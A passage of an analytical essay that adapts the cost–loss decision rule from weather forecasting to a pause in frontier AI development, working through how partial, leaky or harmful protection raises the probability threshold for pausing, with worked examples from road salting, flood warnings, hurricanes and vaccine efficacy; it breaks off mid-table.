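# Partial protection in cost–loss models of a leaky or temporary AI pause

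## The cost–loss model and its assumption that protection works

The cost–loss model is a rule for deciding whether to pay for protection against a danger that may never come. Meteorologists developed it in the twentieth century to put a value on weather forecasts, and its standard examples include salting a road before a frost, protecting a crop and postponing a concrete pour. The rule needs only the probability of the danger, the cost of protection and the size of the loss. When a danger is improbable but the loss would be enormous, the rule favours acting long before anyone is sure the danger will come. People who worry about advanced AI believe it poses this kind of danger, and one possible protection is a pause in making frontier AI (the most capable systems in existence) more capable. But the model assumes that whoever pays for protection gets all of it, which fits salting a road better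 than it fits pausing AI.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a decider can either take one protective action or do nothing, and the danger either comes or stays away. The action costs C. If the danger comes and the decider has done nothing, the loss is L. That gives four possible expenses:

| | Danger occurs | Danger does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C | C |
| **Do not act** | L | 0 |

The two entries in the upper row are the same. A decider who acts pays C and nothing more, whatever happens afterwards. A decider who does nothing is gambling, with a probability p of paying L and a probability 1 − p of paying nothing, so the expected expense is

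pL + (1 − p) × 0 = pL.

Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

act when p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost–loss ratio. It is also the action threshold, because acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the danger is above C/L. If C were larger than L, acting would never have the lower expected cost, so only ratios between 0 and 1 are of interest.

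Thornes (2002), in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts*, gives illustrative figures for a British local authority that must decide each cold night whether to salt its roads. Salting costs £20,000 a night. If ice forms on unsalted roads, accidents and delays cost £160,000. The cost–loss ratio is 20,000/160,000 = 0.125, so the authority should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5 percent. At a 10 percent chance of ice, not salting has an expected loss of £16,000, which is less than the cost of salting. At 20 percent, the expected loss is £32,000, so the authority should salt.

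Thornes also totals the costs for a whole winter. At a motorway site between Leeds and Hull, frost formed on 33 of 77 cold nights (43 percent) in 1995–96. That is far above the threshold, so salting every night (£1.54 million) costs less than never salting (£5.28 million). Following the Met Office's forecasts would have cost £1.34 million. Nearly half of that, £640,000, came from four nights when frost formed without a warning. The six false alarms cost £120,000 in total.

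When protection costs much less than the loss it would prevent, a good decider will often protect against a threat that doesn't come, and a few such cases do not prove that protecting was a mistake. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* presents the fable as a cost–loss table in which the villagers pay C each time they run to the flock, whether or not there is a wolf, and lose L if they stay at home on the day the wolf comes.

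Waiting to act until the danger is more likely than not can be an expensive mistake. Richardson worked this out in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* for probability forecasts of unusual warmth from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Compared with knowing only how often the event happens, a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 who acts at a forecast probability of 10 percent gets 40 percent of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. If the same user acts only when the probability is above 50 percent, the forecasts are worth nothing.

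### Where the model came from

The American meteorologist J. C. Thompson seems to have been the first to put the problem in this form, in 1950, according to Wilks, *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Thompson presented it as a consequence of "the principle of calculated risk". Irving Gringorten derived an equivalent model the same year. Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham had published similar models as early as 1922, though for yes-or-no forecasts. Thompson and Glenn Brier set out a formal derivation in 1955.

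Gringorten wanted to show that the forecaster and the decision maker have separate jobs. Under the rule, the forecaster supplies p and the user, who knows the business, supplies C and L. A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" has chosen one threshold for every user, and it will be the wrong one for most of them. The division is useful outside meteorology too, because two people who disagree about whether to act can find out whether they disagree about the danger or about the cost of avoiding it.

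The meteorologist Allan Murphy tied the model to the scoring of forecasts in 1966. In 1977 he compared what different kinds of forecast are worth to users, in a paper that Wilks credits with apparently the first measure of forecast quality based on economic value. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traces the modern use of the model to these two papers and starts from the same four outcomes. Few people have measured real cost–loss ratios, but the measured ratios tend to be low. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

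### What the model takes for granted

The simple rule covers a single decision, but many weather decisions are repeated. A grower protecting a crop from frost faces the same choice every night until the harvest or until the crop dies, and Wilks shows that even a two-night version has to be solved backwards from the last night. A government considering an AI pause faces a choice more like the grower's than the single decision in the table above. It could pause for three months, look at new evidence and renew, or it could wait a month before deciding. The simple rule leaves out the value of keeping those options open.

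The table also allows only two states of the world and needs a known price for each entry. Thornes repeats the conditions that Thompson and Brier attached to their rule in 1955: the decision-maker knows the costs and damages in money, minds a loss in proportion to its size, and knows the probability precisely. Thornes thinks that a road authority can reasonably estimate the money and its own attitude to loss, but that the probability becomes clear only after the event. None of these conditions holds for an AI catastrophe. Assuming round numbers for C and L at least makes it possible to isolate the effect of imperfect protection.

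A risk-neutral decider minds a loss in proportion to its size, and so regards a 1-in-50 chance of losing 100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 2. Most people are not risk-neutral, and Richardson shows that a risk-averse user should start protecting at a probability below C/L. Thompson thought risk aversion was normal in business. In *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a report for NASA, Thompson (1972) reasoned that a firm with limited capital cannot rely on its losses averaging out over time, because a run of bad luck could put it out of business first. Under Thompson's cautious strategy, a user in Seattle with a cost–loss ratio of 0.40 would start protecting against rain at a forecast probability of 0.25.

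Stephenson finds a similar gap for rare hazards. In an example with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 and an event that occurs on one day in thirty, the warning system that minimises the average loss raises a false alarm on 8 percent of days without the event, while the system that minimises the risk of a very large total loss does so on 23 percent. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no long-run average, so the plain rule is probably too reluctant to act in this respect.

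The model also assumes that protection works completely. Wilks writes that if the decider acts, the effects of the bad weather are "completely negated". The upper left-hand cell of the table, where the decider has acted and the danger has arrived, therefore contains only the cost C. This assumption is generous even for weather. Thompson's survey for NASA put American weather losses at about $12.7 billion a year, of which practical measures could have averted $5.3 billion (42 percent) given adequate warning. Richardson allows for partial protection by comparing the cost with only the part of the loss that the action can prevent.

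Risk aversion also favors acting less clearly once protection can fail. When protection is complete, acting rules out the worst outcome, so a risk-averse decision-maker will pay more than the expected loss to act. When protection can fail, the worst outcome is paying C and still suffering L, which can happen only if the decision-maker acts.

### A pause as the protective action

In the AI version of the problem, the protective action is a pause in work that makes frontier AI more capable. Existing models stay in use, and safety research may continue. How to use the computing power freed from capability work is a separate choice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast a frontier company should develop AI, distinguishes between using all of that computing power to serve customers and using it for safety research. The difference matters a good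 deal because time alone does not make anyone safer.

The danger is a catastrophe caused by AI that speeds up its own development. Gan defines this catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. AI models can already do AI research. Better models speed up that research, which produces still better models, and this loop may become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

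The equivalent of the frost forecast is ambiguous evidence that the loop has started. If a company's models began to improve twice as fast as they did a year earlier, that might be the start of a runaway process or a one-off gain from new chips. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI development, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate progress.

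The running illustration uses C/L = 0.02, a ratio chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate of what a pause would cost. If the catastrophe would cost 100 units, a pause costs 2, and the action threshold is a 2 percent probability of catastrophe. If the estimated probability is 5 percent, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5, so pausing at a cost of 2 is the better choice. At 1 percent, the expected loss is only 1, so pausing costs too much. A decider who paused every time the probability was exactly 2 percent should expect 49 out of 50 pauses to turn out to have been unnecessary.

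The p in the formula is the probability of catastrophe if nobody pauses, which is easy to confuse with the larger probability that self-accelerating development has begun. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments Gan uses as inputs, gives a worked example in which AI develops at full speed from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts, and it puts the chance of catastrophe in that example at 75 percent. Suppose the only danger comes from such a run. Someone who accepts the 75 percent would reach the 2 percent threshold once they were 2.7 percent confident that the run had begun, because 0.75 × 0.027 is about 0.02. Someone who thinks only one such run in ten would end in catastrophe would need to be 20 percent confident. Both figures for the danger are judgments, so two people who agree on how likely it is that the run has begun can still be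 on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period of time attached to it, and pauses are about time. Gan therefore works with the hazard, which is the probability that the catastrophe strikes in a given month if the world has escaped it up to then. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

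1 − exp(−H).

If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12) = 0.113, or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. A second year at the same hazard raises H to 0.24 and the probability to 21 percent. H is easier to work with when pauses differ in length because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across periods.

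The 2 percent threshold corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.0202. At 0.01 a month, doing nothing reaches that level in just over two months. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or about 0.077 a month if spread evenly over the 18 months that the group expects full-speed development to take.

To protect as completely as the classic model requires, a pause would have to reduce the cumulative hazard to zero and keep it there. Even aside from any danger posed by models already in use, a pause can fall short of this in four ways. It can end before anyone has learned how to make the next generation of models safe, in which case the hazard returns. It can bind some developers but not others, who continue and may take the lead. In the baseline of one formal model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower takes 12 months to overtake a leader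 that pauses alone. The halted work can also move to a country where the pause does not apply, or continue in secret inside a company that claims to have stopped.

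## When protection averts only part of the loss

A pause that falls short in any of these ways still has a cost, but it leaves part of the danger in place. The effectiveness, e, is the share of the expected loss that an action averts, and the residual loss is the rest. The classic model assumes complete protection, or e = 1, while at e = 0 the action averts nothing. Nobody has measured e for an AI pause, so every value given below for a pause is an assumption used to show how the rule behaves.

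### Deriving the corrected rule

Partial protection changes one cell of the cost–loss table, the one in which the decider has acted and the danger comes anyway:

| | Danger occurs | Danger does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C + (1 − e)L | C |
| **Do not act** | L | 0 |

A decider who acts now pays C for certain and, with probability p, also suffers the rest of the loss. The expected expense of acting is

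C + p(1 − e)L.

The expected expense of doing nothing is still pL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. If e is positive, dividing by eL gives the corrected rule:

act when p > C/(eL).

With complete protection this is the old rule. With the illustrative cost–loss ratio of 0.02, the action threshold rises as follows:

| Effectiveness (e) | Action threshold |
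|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 100% |

At e = 0.02 the pause breaks even only if catastrophe is certain, and at lower values of e no probability is high enough to justify it. The threshold rises faster as e gets smaller. A fall in e from 1 (a complete pause) to 0.9 raises the threshold from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, but a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 10 percent to 20 percent.

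In the earlier example, with C = 2, L = 100 and a 5 percent probability, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5. A pause that is half effective (e = 0.5) costs 2 and leaves an expected loss of 2.5, for a total of 4.5, so it is still better than doing nothing. At e = 0.3 the total is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The break-even point is e = C/(pL) = 0.4. This formula is useful when people agree about the danger but disagree about the pause, because it shows how effective the pause would have to be.

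The correction also raises how sure someone must be that self-accelerating development has begun. For a person who accepts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the required confidence rises from 2.7 percent with a complete pause to 5.3 percent at e = 0.5 and about 27 percent at e = 0.1.

Protection can halve the damage from a flood, but an irreversible loss of human control over AI either happens or does not. For a pause, e = 0.5 therefore mostly means halving the probability of catastrophe, say from 10 percent to 5 percent. A risk-neutral decision-maker treats this the same as halving the damage, because the rule depends only on the product of probability and loss.

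### Protectable and unprotectable loss

Researchers who study flood warnings need the corrected rule because a warning cannot save a whole house. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, divide the loss from a flood into a part that people can avoid by responding to a warning, Lₐ, and a part that they cannot, Lᵤ. If P is the forecast probability of a flood, a warning is worth issuing when

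C + P × Lᵤ < P × (Lₐ + Lᵤ).

The unavoidable loss appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves P > C/Lₐ. Since Lₐ equals eL, this is the corrected rule in other symbols. Harm that will happen whether or not anyone pauses is therefore no reason to pause, though it is a reason to worry and perhaps to look for some other protection.

Richardson gets the same result from a more general table, in which each of the four outcomes has its own price. Write C₁₁ for the expense when the user acts and the event occurs, C₁₂ when the user acts and it does not, C₂₁ when the user does nothing and the event occurs, and C₂₂ when the user does nothing and it does not. The threshold is

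(C₁₂ − C₂₂) / (C₂₁ − C₂₂ + C₁₂ − C₁₁).

Substituting the four entries from the table above gives a numerator of C and a denominator of L + C − C − (1 − e)L = eL. Richardson interprets the denominator as the protectable loss, and shows that every earlier result about the value of forecasts still holds if C/(eL) replaces C/L. A user with leaky protection is thus in the same position as a user with perfect protection and a higher cost–loss ratio. With e = 0.1, the ratio for the illustrative pause rises from 0.02 to 0.2, which is above every measured ratio on Richardson's list.

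Papers in this literature define the cost–loss ratio with different denominators, so anyone who borrows a ratio should check which one it uses. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, divide the cost by the avoidable loss. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same name and Greek letter for the cost divided by the loss from ice on an unprotected road, and takes that ratio as the theoretical threshold. The two definitions agree only if salting prevents the entire loss. Dividing a ratio that already uses the avoidable loss by e would correct for leaks twice.

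### What flood warnings suggest about effectiveness

Flood researchers estimate effectiveness by breaking it into steps. Verkade and Werner start with the damage that a perfect response could avoid and multiply it by four fractions: the probability that the forecast comes in time, the share of residents available to respond, the share of those who do respond, and the share of households that respond effectively. The British government's targets for these fractions multiply to 0.5. The product can be this low even when every fraction is fairly high, since four fractions of 0.84 also multiply to about 0.5.

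A pause also has to start in time, reach the developers who pose the danger and hold for its full length, and somebody has to use the time well. If each of these four steps were 70 percent successful and the fractions multiplied as they do for floods, e would be 0.24 and the threshold 8.3 percent. Someone who considers only one step at a time could easily think the pause was much more effective than that.

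The same study applies the method to the White Cart Water, a river that flows through southern Glasgow and rises about three hours after rain. Without warnings, the expected flood damage is £394,695 a year. If forecasts were perfect, with no missed floods or false alarms, an hour's notice would avert 2 percent of that damage, three hours' notice 3 percent, and five hours' notice 11 percent. A sixth hour would add nothing. With so little warning, people can move some of their belongings, but the study assumes that damage to the buildings stays the same.

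These are model results for one small river, and they leave out the cost of responding, so they can't be used to estimate how effective an AI pause would be. They do show that e can be very low even when p is known perfectly. Better methods for detecting self-accelerating AI development would help a government pause at the right moment, but the pause might still avert little of the loss.

Waiting for better evidence can also make protection less effective. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) models this trade-off in an idealised case based on river forecasts for Akokoro, Uganda. Forecasts become more accurate as a flood approaches, but protective work takes time, so starting late prevents less of the damage. The best time to act depended on the quality of the forecasts, the local geography and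 the practical details of the action.

A pause could face the same trade-off. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, a pause now would have an effectiveness of 0.6, and C and L are still 2 and 100. Pausing now averts an expected loss of 3 at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 1. Suppose also that waiting a few months would settle much of the uncertainty: the probability has a one-in-four chance of rising to 20 percent and a three-in-four chance of dropping to zero. If a late pause were as effective as an early one, waiting would be better, with an expected gain of 2.5. If a late pause had an effectiveness of only 0.1, waiting would gain nothing, because a 20 percent probability would be exactly at the threshold for pausing. Waiting and pausing now have the same expected gain when the late pause has an effectiveness of 0.3.

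Bischiniotis and colleagues found that even uncertain early forecasts can be valuable if they trigger a preliminary action that makes the main one easier later. The preparations that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for would be a preliminary action of this kind. They might cost much less than a pause and keep a later pause from losing as much of its effectiveness.

### Cost per unit of protection

The corrected threshold can also be written as (C/e)/L, where C/e is the cost per unit of protection. A complete pause that costs 2 and a pause that averts a quarter of the expected loss for 0.5 both cost 2 per unit, so with a loss of 100 both have a threshold of 2 percent. The weakness of a pause is therefore not an objection to it without an estimate of its cost.

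However, the cost of a pause may not fall in proportion to its effectiveness. Warning systems have fixed setup and maintenance costs, which Verkade and Werner include in the cost of each warning for simplicity. A pause would probably have fixed costs too, such as negotiating its terms and employing inspectors. Suppose half of the 2-unit cost is fixed and the other half shrinks in proportion to effectiveness. A quarter-strength pause then costs 1.25 units, or 5 per unit of effectiveness, so its threshold is 5 percent. A one-tenth-strength pause costs 1.1 units, or 11 per unit of effectiveness, so its threshold is 11 percent.

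An unplanned leak is worse than a deliberately narrower pause. A government that chooses a narrower pause avoids some of the cost, while one whose pause fails halfway through may already have incurred all of it. In that case e falls, C stays the same, and the threshold rises by the full correction.

Two pauses with the same threshold can differ greatly in value. At a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, the complete pause lowers the expected expense from 5 to 2, while the quarter-strength pause lowers it only to 4.25. The threshold shows only whether an action is better than doing nothing, so choosing among several actions requires comparing their expected expenses.

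### A large loss can make up for weak protection

Because the denominator is e times L, a loss 100 times larger offsets an effectiveness 100 times smaller. If a pause costs 2 and the catastrophe would cost 10,000, a pause that averts 1 percent of the expected loss has a threshold of 2 percent. A complete pause that also costs 2 has the same threshold when the catastrophe would cost 100.

Hurricane forecasting shows that averting a modest share of a large loss can be worth a lot of money. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes, including damage, recovery and spending on protection, by 19 percent. The average saving of $2 billion per hurricane is more than the federal budget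 for weather forecasting in 2015.

The 19 percent measures the effect of better forecasts, not of evacuations or sandbags, so it is not a value of e. It is also much better supported than any number for an AI pause could be. Molina and Rudik could compare many counties and storms with different forecast errors. When a forecast was 10 metres per second too low, damage in a county was $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes with and without a pause.

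### When protection adds danger

The value of e can also be negative, if a pause makes later progress faster, lets less careful developers take the lead or moves the work to places with weaker safeguards. The expected expense of acting is still C + p(1 − e)L, but 1 − e is now greater than 1, so acting costs C and also increases the expected loss.

If e is below zero, a pause that costs anything is worse than doing nothing at every probability of danger, and even a free pause is harmful if there is any danger. The pause is justified only when peL > C. Dividing by eL, which is negative, reverses the inequality, so the condition becomes p < C/(eL). For a pause with any cost, C/(eL) is negative, so no probability can satisfy this condition.

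When e is negative, a larger loss increases the net harm from pausing, so people who fear the catastrophe more have more reason to avoid the pause. Suppose e = −0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent. With L = 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 and pausing has an expected expense of 2 + 5.5 = 7.5, a net harm of 2.5. With L = 10,000, the figures are 500 and 552, a net harm of 52.

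Verkade and Werner also find that a warning system can leave people worse off than no system. On the White Cart, forecasts more than an hour ahead raised the total expense for users with high cost–loss ratios, because those users paid too much for false alarms. A cheaper response would solve that problem. If e is negative, however, the pause itself causes harm, which would continue even if C were zero.

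Nobody will know e exactly, and even its sign may be uncertain. A risk-neutral decider can use the average, because the expected expense is linear in e. If a pause is equally likely to have an effectiveness of 0.4 or −0.2, the average is 0.1 and the threshold is 20 percent. If −0.2 is twice as likely as 0.4, the average is zero and no probability justifies the pause.

### Effectiveness where the danger is real

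That average must cover only the worlds in which the danger is real. If no catastrophe was coming, a pause has nothing to avert, so how smoothly it goes doesn't affect the expected loss. These worlds are easy to include by accident. A pause might go very well when progress is slow and little is at stake, and a government that judged pauses by such cases would overestimate how much protection the next one would give.

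Suppose that the danger could take two forms. In the fast form, AI improves so quickly that a pause comes late and averts only a tenth of the expected loss. In the slow form it averts 60 percent. If three-quarters of the real dangers are fast, the effectiveness is

e = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225,

and the threshold is 0.02/0.225, or about 8.9 percent. Someone who simply averaged 0.1 and 0.6 would get 0.35 and a threshold of 5.7 percent. At a 7 percent probability of catastrophe the mistake changes the decision. With L = 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 7. The careless average puts the total expense of a pause at 6.55, which looks like a saving, but the correct figure is about 7.43. (The weights are shares of the real dangers because both forms are assumed to cause the same loss. If one form were worse, it would need more weight.)

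The White Cart figures illustrate why effectiveness and danger might be related in this way. The river rises quickly, and residents can save less when they have less notice. Whether AI dangers follow the same pattern is a matter of judgment, but a danger that develops over weeks would probably give a government less chance to respond than one that develops over years.

A warning sign can raise p, the probability of catastrophe, while lowering e, the average effectiveness of a pause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a fast catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of a slow one. The average effectiveness is 0.475 and the threshold is 4.2 percent, so at a total probability of 4 percent a pause is just short of being worthwhile. Then a company's models improve with alarming speed, and the chance of a fast catastrophe rises to 7 percent while the chance of a slow one stays at 3. The total probability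 is now 10 percent, two and a half times what it was. But the added danger is all from fast catastrophes, which a pause does little to prevent, so e falls to 0.25 and the threshold rises to 8 percent. The pause is now worthwhile, but the expected loss it averts has grown by only about a third, from 1.9 to 2.5 percent of the loss a catastrophe would cause.

### Does an enormous loss make the correction irrelevant?

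This arithmetic may seem irrelevant to someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction. If L is a million and a pause costs 2, the break-even effectiveness at a 5 percent probability is 0.00004 (1 in 25,000), so almost any pause that does some good would meet it. Even if the correction multiplies the threshold by ten or a hundred, the result will still be tiny.

This objection is sound if e is reliably positive, the probability is not tiny, and the cost does not grow along with the loss. Anyone who gets an enormous L by counting everything that future generations would lose in a catastrophe must also count what those generations would lose from the pause, including any benefits of AI that are delayed or never arrive. If that raised the cost from 2 to 20,000, the cost–loss ratio would return to 0.02 and the thresholds in the table would apply again.

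The condition on the probability matters for more speculative dangers. Stephenson considers a hazard that becomes increasingly rare. Because no loss is infinite, the cost–loss ratio cannot shrink to zero, so the probability eventually drops below it, and never protecting then has a lower expected loss than always protecting. That result assumes complete protection. With partial protection, the probability drops below the threshold sooner because the threshold rises from C/L to C/(eL).

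The objection fails outright on the sign of e, the pause's effectiveness. Suppose a pause is equally likely to have an effectiveness of 0.01 or −0.02, for an average of −0.005. With a loss of a million and a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, the pause adds 250 to the expected loss, which is 125 times its cost, C. An enormous L makes C unimportant but magnifies the effect of e, so the decision depends entirely on whether the pause reduces the danger or increases it.

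A decider who cares about the worst case instead of the average faces the same problem. If they ignored cost and wanted only to make the catastrophe less likely, they would accept a pause with an effectiveness (e) of 0.1 but reject any pause with a negative e.

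## Protection that blocks some threats completely and protection that weakens them all

A pause that is "80 percent effective" could make a catastrophe 80 percent less likely or 80 percent less damaging. It could also have an 80 percent chance of working perfectly, or be sure to remove 80 percent of the danger present in any month. The corrected threshold uses one symbol, e, for all four. This is harmless when a risk-neutral decider faces a single moment of danger, because all four avert the same expected loss. The differences can matter a great deal if the danger lasts for years or the decider is risk-averse.

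### Lowering the chance of a loss or lowering its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of reducing a risk. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Self-insurance, which involves no insurer, makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) surveys the next fifty years of research, in which self-protection proved much harder to understand than self-insurance.

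A pause is mainly self-protection, since it can make an irreversible loss of human control less likely but can do little to reduce the harm if it happens. A pause might also work as self-insurance against a lesser accident, because a less capable model might do less damage. Another form of self-insurance against AI would be keeping power stations and water systems able to run by hand. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies both ideas to the security of countries.

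*Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, defines precaution as action against a possible harm while information is limited and may improve later. A pause that begins on ambiguous evidence also fits this definition.

### One draw or a new draw every month

Vaccine researchers had to divide effectiveness further, because a vaccine can fail in different ways. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vaccine that is 80 percent effective at preventing infection. An all-or-nothing vaccine would protect 80 percent of recipients completely and the other 20 percent not at all. A leaky vaccine would cut every recipient's chance of infection at each exposure by 80 percent. Researchers usually can't tell which kind they have, because they would need to follow people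 through repeated, known exposures to find out.

An AI pause protects one world instead of millions of people, so in the all-or-nothing version, e is the probability that the pause works completely for as long as it lasts. Otherwise, the pause does nothing. A leaky pause multiplies each month's danger by 1 − e.

Suppose that without a pause the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent a month, and that e = 0.8. Over 12 months the unprotected risk is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent. An all-or-nothing pause leaves a fifth of that, or 9.2 percent. A leaky pause lowers the monthly chance to 1 percent, which compounds to 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4 percent. The two agree exactly for a single month and then separate:

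| Duration of the danger | Risk with no pause | Risk with an all-or-nothing pause | Risk with a leaky pause | Share of the risk that the leaky pause averts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 12 months | 46% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 75% |
| 60 months | 95% | 19% | 45% | 53% |
| 120 months | 99.8% | 20% | 70% | 30% |

In terms of the cumulative hazard H, an all-or-nothing pause leaves a risk of

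(1 − e)(1 − exp(−H)),

and a leaky pause leaves

1 − exp(−(1 − e)H).

However large H becomes, the all-or-nothing risk cannot exceed 1 − e, which is 20 percent here, while the leaky risk keeps rising towards 100 percent. (The table compounds a 5 percent chance month by month. Putting H = 0.05 a month into the formulas gives nearly the same figures, such as 45 percent instead of 46 for the first year without a pause.)

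The gap opens because time without a catastrophe lowers the estimated risk under an all-or-nothing pause but not under a leaky one. After 12 months without a catastrophe, the probability that the all-or-nothing pause works has risen from 80 to 88 percent, and the risk in the next month has fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. After 60 such months, the risk in the next month is below 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent under a leaky pause.

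A leaky pause therefore becomes less effective the longer it has to hold. Cutting the risk by 80 percent each month cuts it by much less than 80 percent over a decade. The reduction in cumulative risk, measured in percentage points, also shrinks eventually, after peaking at 54 at about 40 months. That is no reason to lift the pause at 40 months, because in any month the world reaches, the pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent.

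The difference between the two kinds of pause matters more when the initial danger is larger. With e = 0.8 and a danger of 0.1 percent a month, the five-year risk is 5.8 percent without a pause and about 1.2 percent with either kind. If the risk without a pause is instead 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for full-speed development, an all-or-nothing pause would leave 15 percent and a leaky one 24 percent.

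### Which kind a pause would be

Nobody knows which kind a real pause would be, and it probably depends on why the pause fails. The pause is leaky if someone tries to train a forbidden model every month and inspectors catch four attempts in five. It is all-or-nothing if the rules might contain a single loophole that would make them worthless from the first day.

A pause that completely stops most threats, but not all of them, is still leaky because it only lowers the monthly danger. Suppose five developers each add about one percentage point to the monthly danger, and four of them stop entirely. The fifth still adds its point every month, so the world faces the leaky figures, 11.4 percent after one year and 45 percent after five. The all-or-nothing figures would apply if there were only one source of danger and an 80 percent chance that the pause would stop it completely.

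A pause could also combine both kinds of failure. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* describes vaccines between the extremes, including one that gives some people partial protection and others none. Lee and colleagues model such a vaccine by multiplying the share of people who get any protection by the strength of that protection. Suppose a pause has a 90 percent chance of taking effect and, if it does, cuts the monthly danger by 89 percent. Its effectiveness for a single month is still about 80 percent (0.9 × 0.89), but the risk over five years is 35 percent.

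### Evidence from vaccines

Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic that would have infected 90 percent of a population without vaccination. When half the people had received a vaccine that was 60 percent effective, the epidemic infected 50 percent of the population if the vaccine was all-or-nothing and 63 percent if it was leaky. The all-or-nothing vaccine did at least as well as the leaky one in every scenario they tried. The difference was largest when the vaccine was about 50 percent effective and the disease spread fast, because vaccinated people were then exposed repeatedly.

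In an epidemic, infections cause more infections, but the pause calculation has no such feedback. The size of the difference therefore does not carry over from epidemics to pauses, but its direction does. Anyone who models a leaky pause as all-or-nothing will overestimate how much it protects.

Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, points out that leaky protection is weakest for the people who are exposed most. In Edlefsen's example, a vaccine blocks half of the exposures that would otherwise cause infection. It protects about half of the people who face one such exposure, but only about 0.2 percent (0.5⁹) of those who face nine.

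A leaky pause has the same weakness when the hazard is unknown. Over two years, with e = 0.8, it averts 78 percent of the risk if the chance of catastrophe without protection is 1 percent a month, but only 47 percent if that chance is 15 percent a month. The share averted falls even though the pause starts on time and is equally strong every month.

The same observations can also support two different figures for effectiveness. If someone watched many worlds for a year and found a risk of 46 percent without a pause and 11.4 percent with one, the pause would be 75 percent effective under the all-or-nothing model and 80 percent effective under the leaky model. Halloran, Haber and Longini (1992), in *Interpretation and Estimation of Vaccine Efficacy under Heterogeneity*, derive bounds on vaccine efficacy from this ambiguity. The lower bound applies if the vaccine protects some people completely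 and others not at all, and the upper bound applies if everyone benefits equally.

Some real gaps are wider. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, describe a whooping cough vaccine study from the 1930s in which cases per year of observation implied an efficacy of 85 percent. Among children exposed to whooping cough at home, 29 of 83 vaccinated and 143 of 160 unvaccinated fell ill, which implies an efficacy of only 61 percent. A leaky vaccine would produce this pattern, because living with a sick brother or sister means long and repeated contact, but other explanations are possible.

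Halloran and colleagues also show how a change in behaviour can cancel protection. In their hypothetical trial, a vaccine halves the chance of infection at each exposure, but people who know they are vaccinated double their contacts. Both groups end up with 100 infections among 5,000 people, so the vaccine appears useless. For a leaky pause with e = 0.8, the underlying danger would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit, because 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1. At e = 0.5, it would only have to double. A rise beyond that point would make the overall effectiveness negative. A government could cause some of the rise if it treated a pause as a reason to drop its other safeguards.

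### Why risk aversion need not favour imperfect protection

People who dislike risk more may not be keener on a pause. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that greater risk aversion leads people to choose more self-insurance, which makes the worst outcome less bad, but doesn't always lead them to choose more self-protection, which makes that outcome less likely. Self-protection also makes the worst outcome worse, because the cost of protection is added to the loss.

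Peter gives an example with numbers. A person with 200 has a 65 percent chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35 percent. The final wealth in each case, with its probability, is:

| | Loss happens | Loss does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay 30** | 70 (35%) | 170 (65%) |
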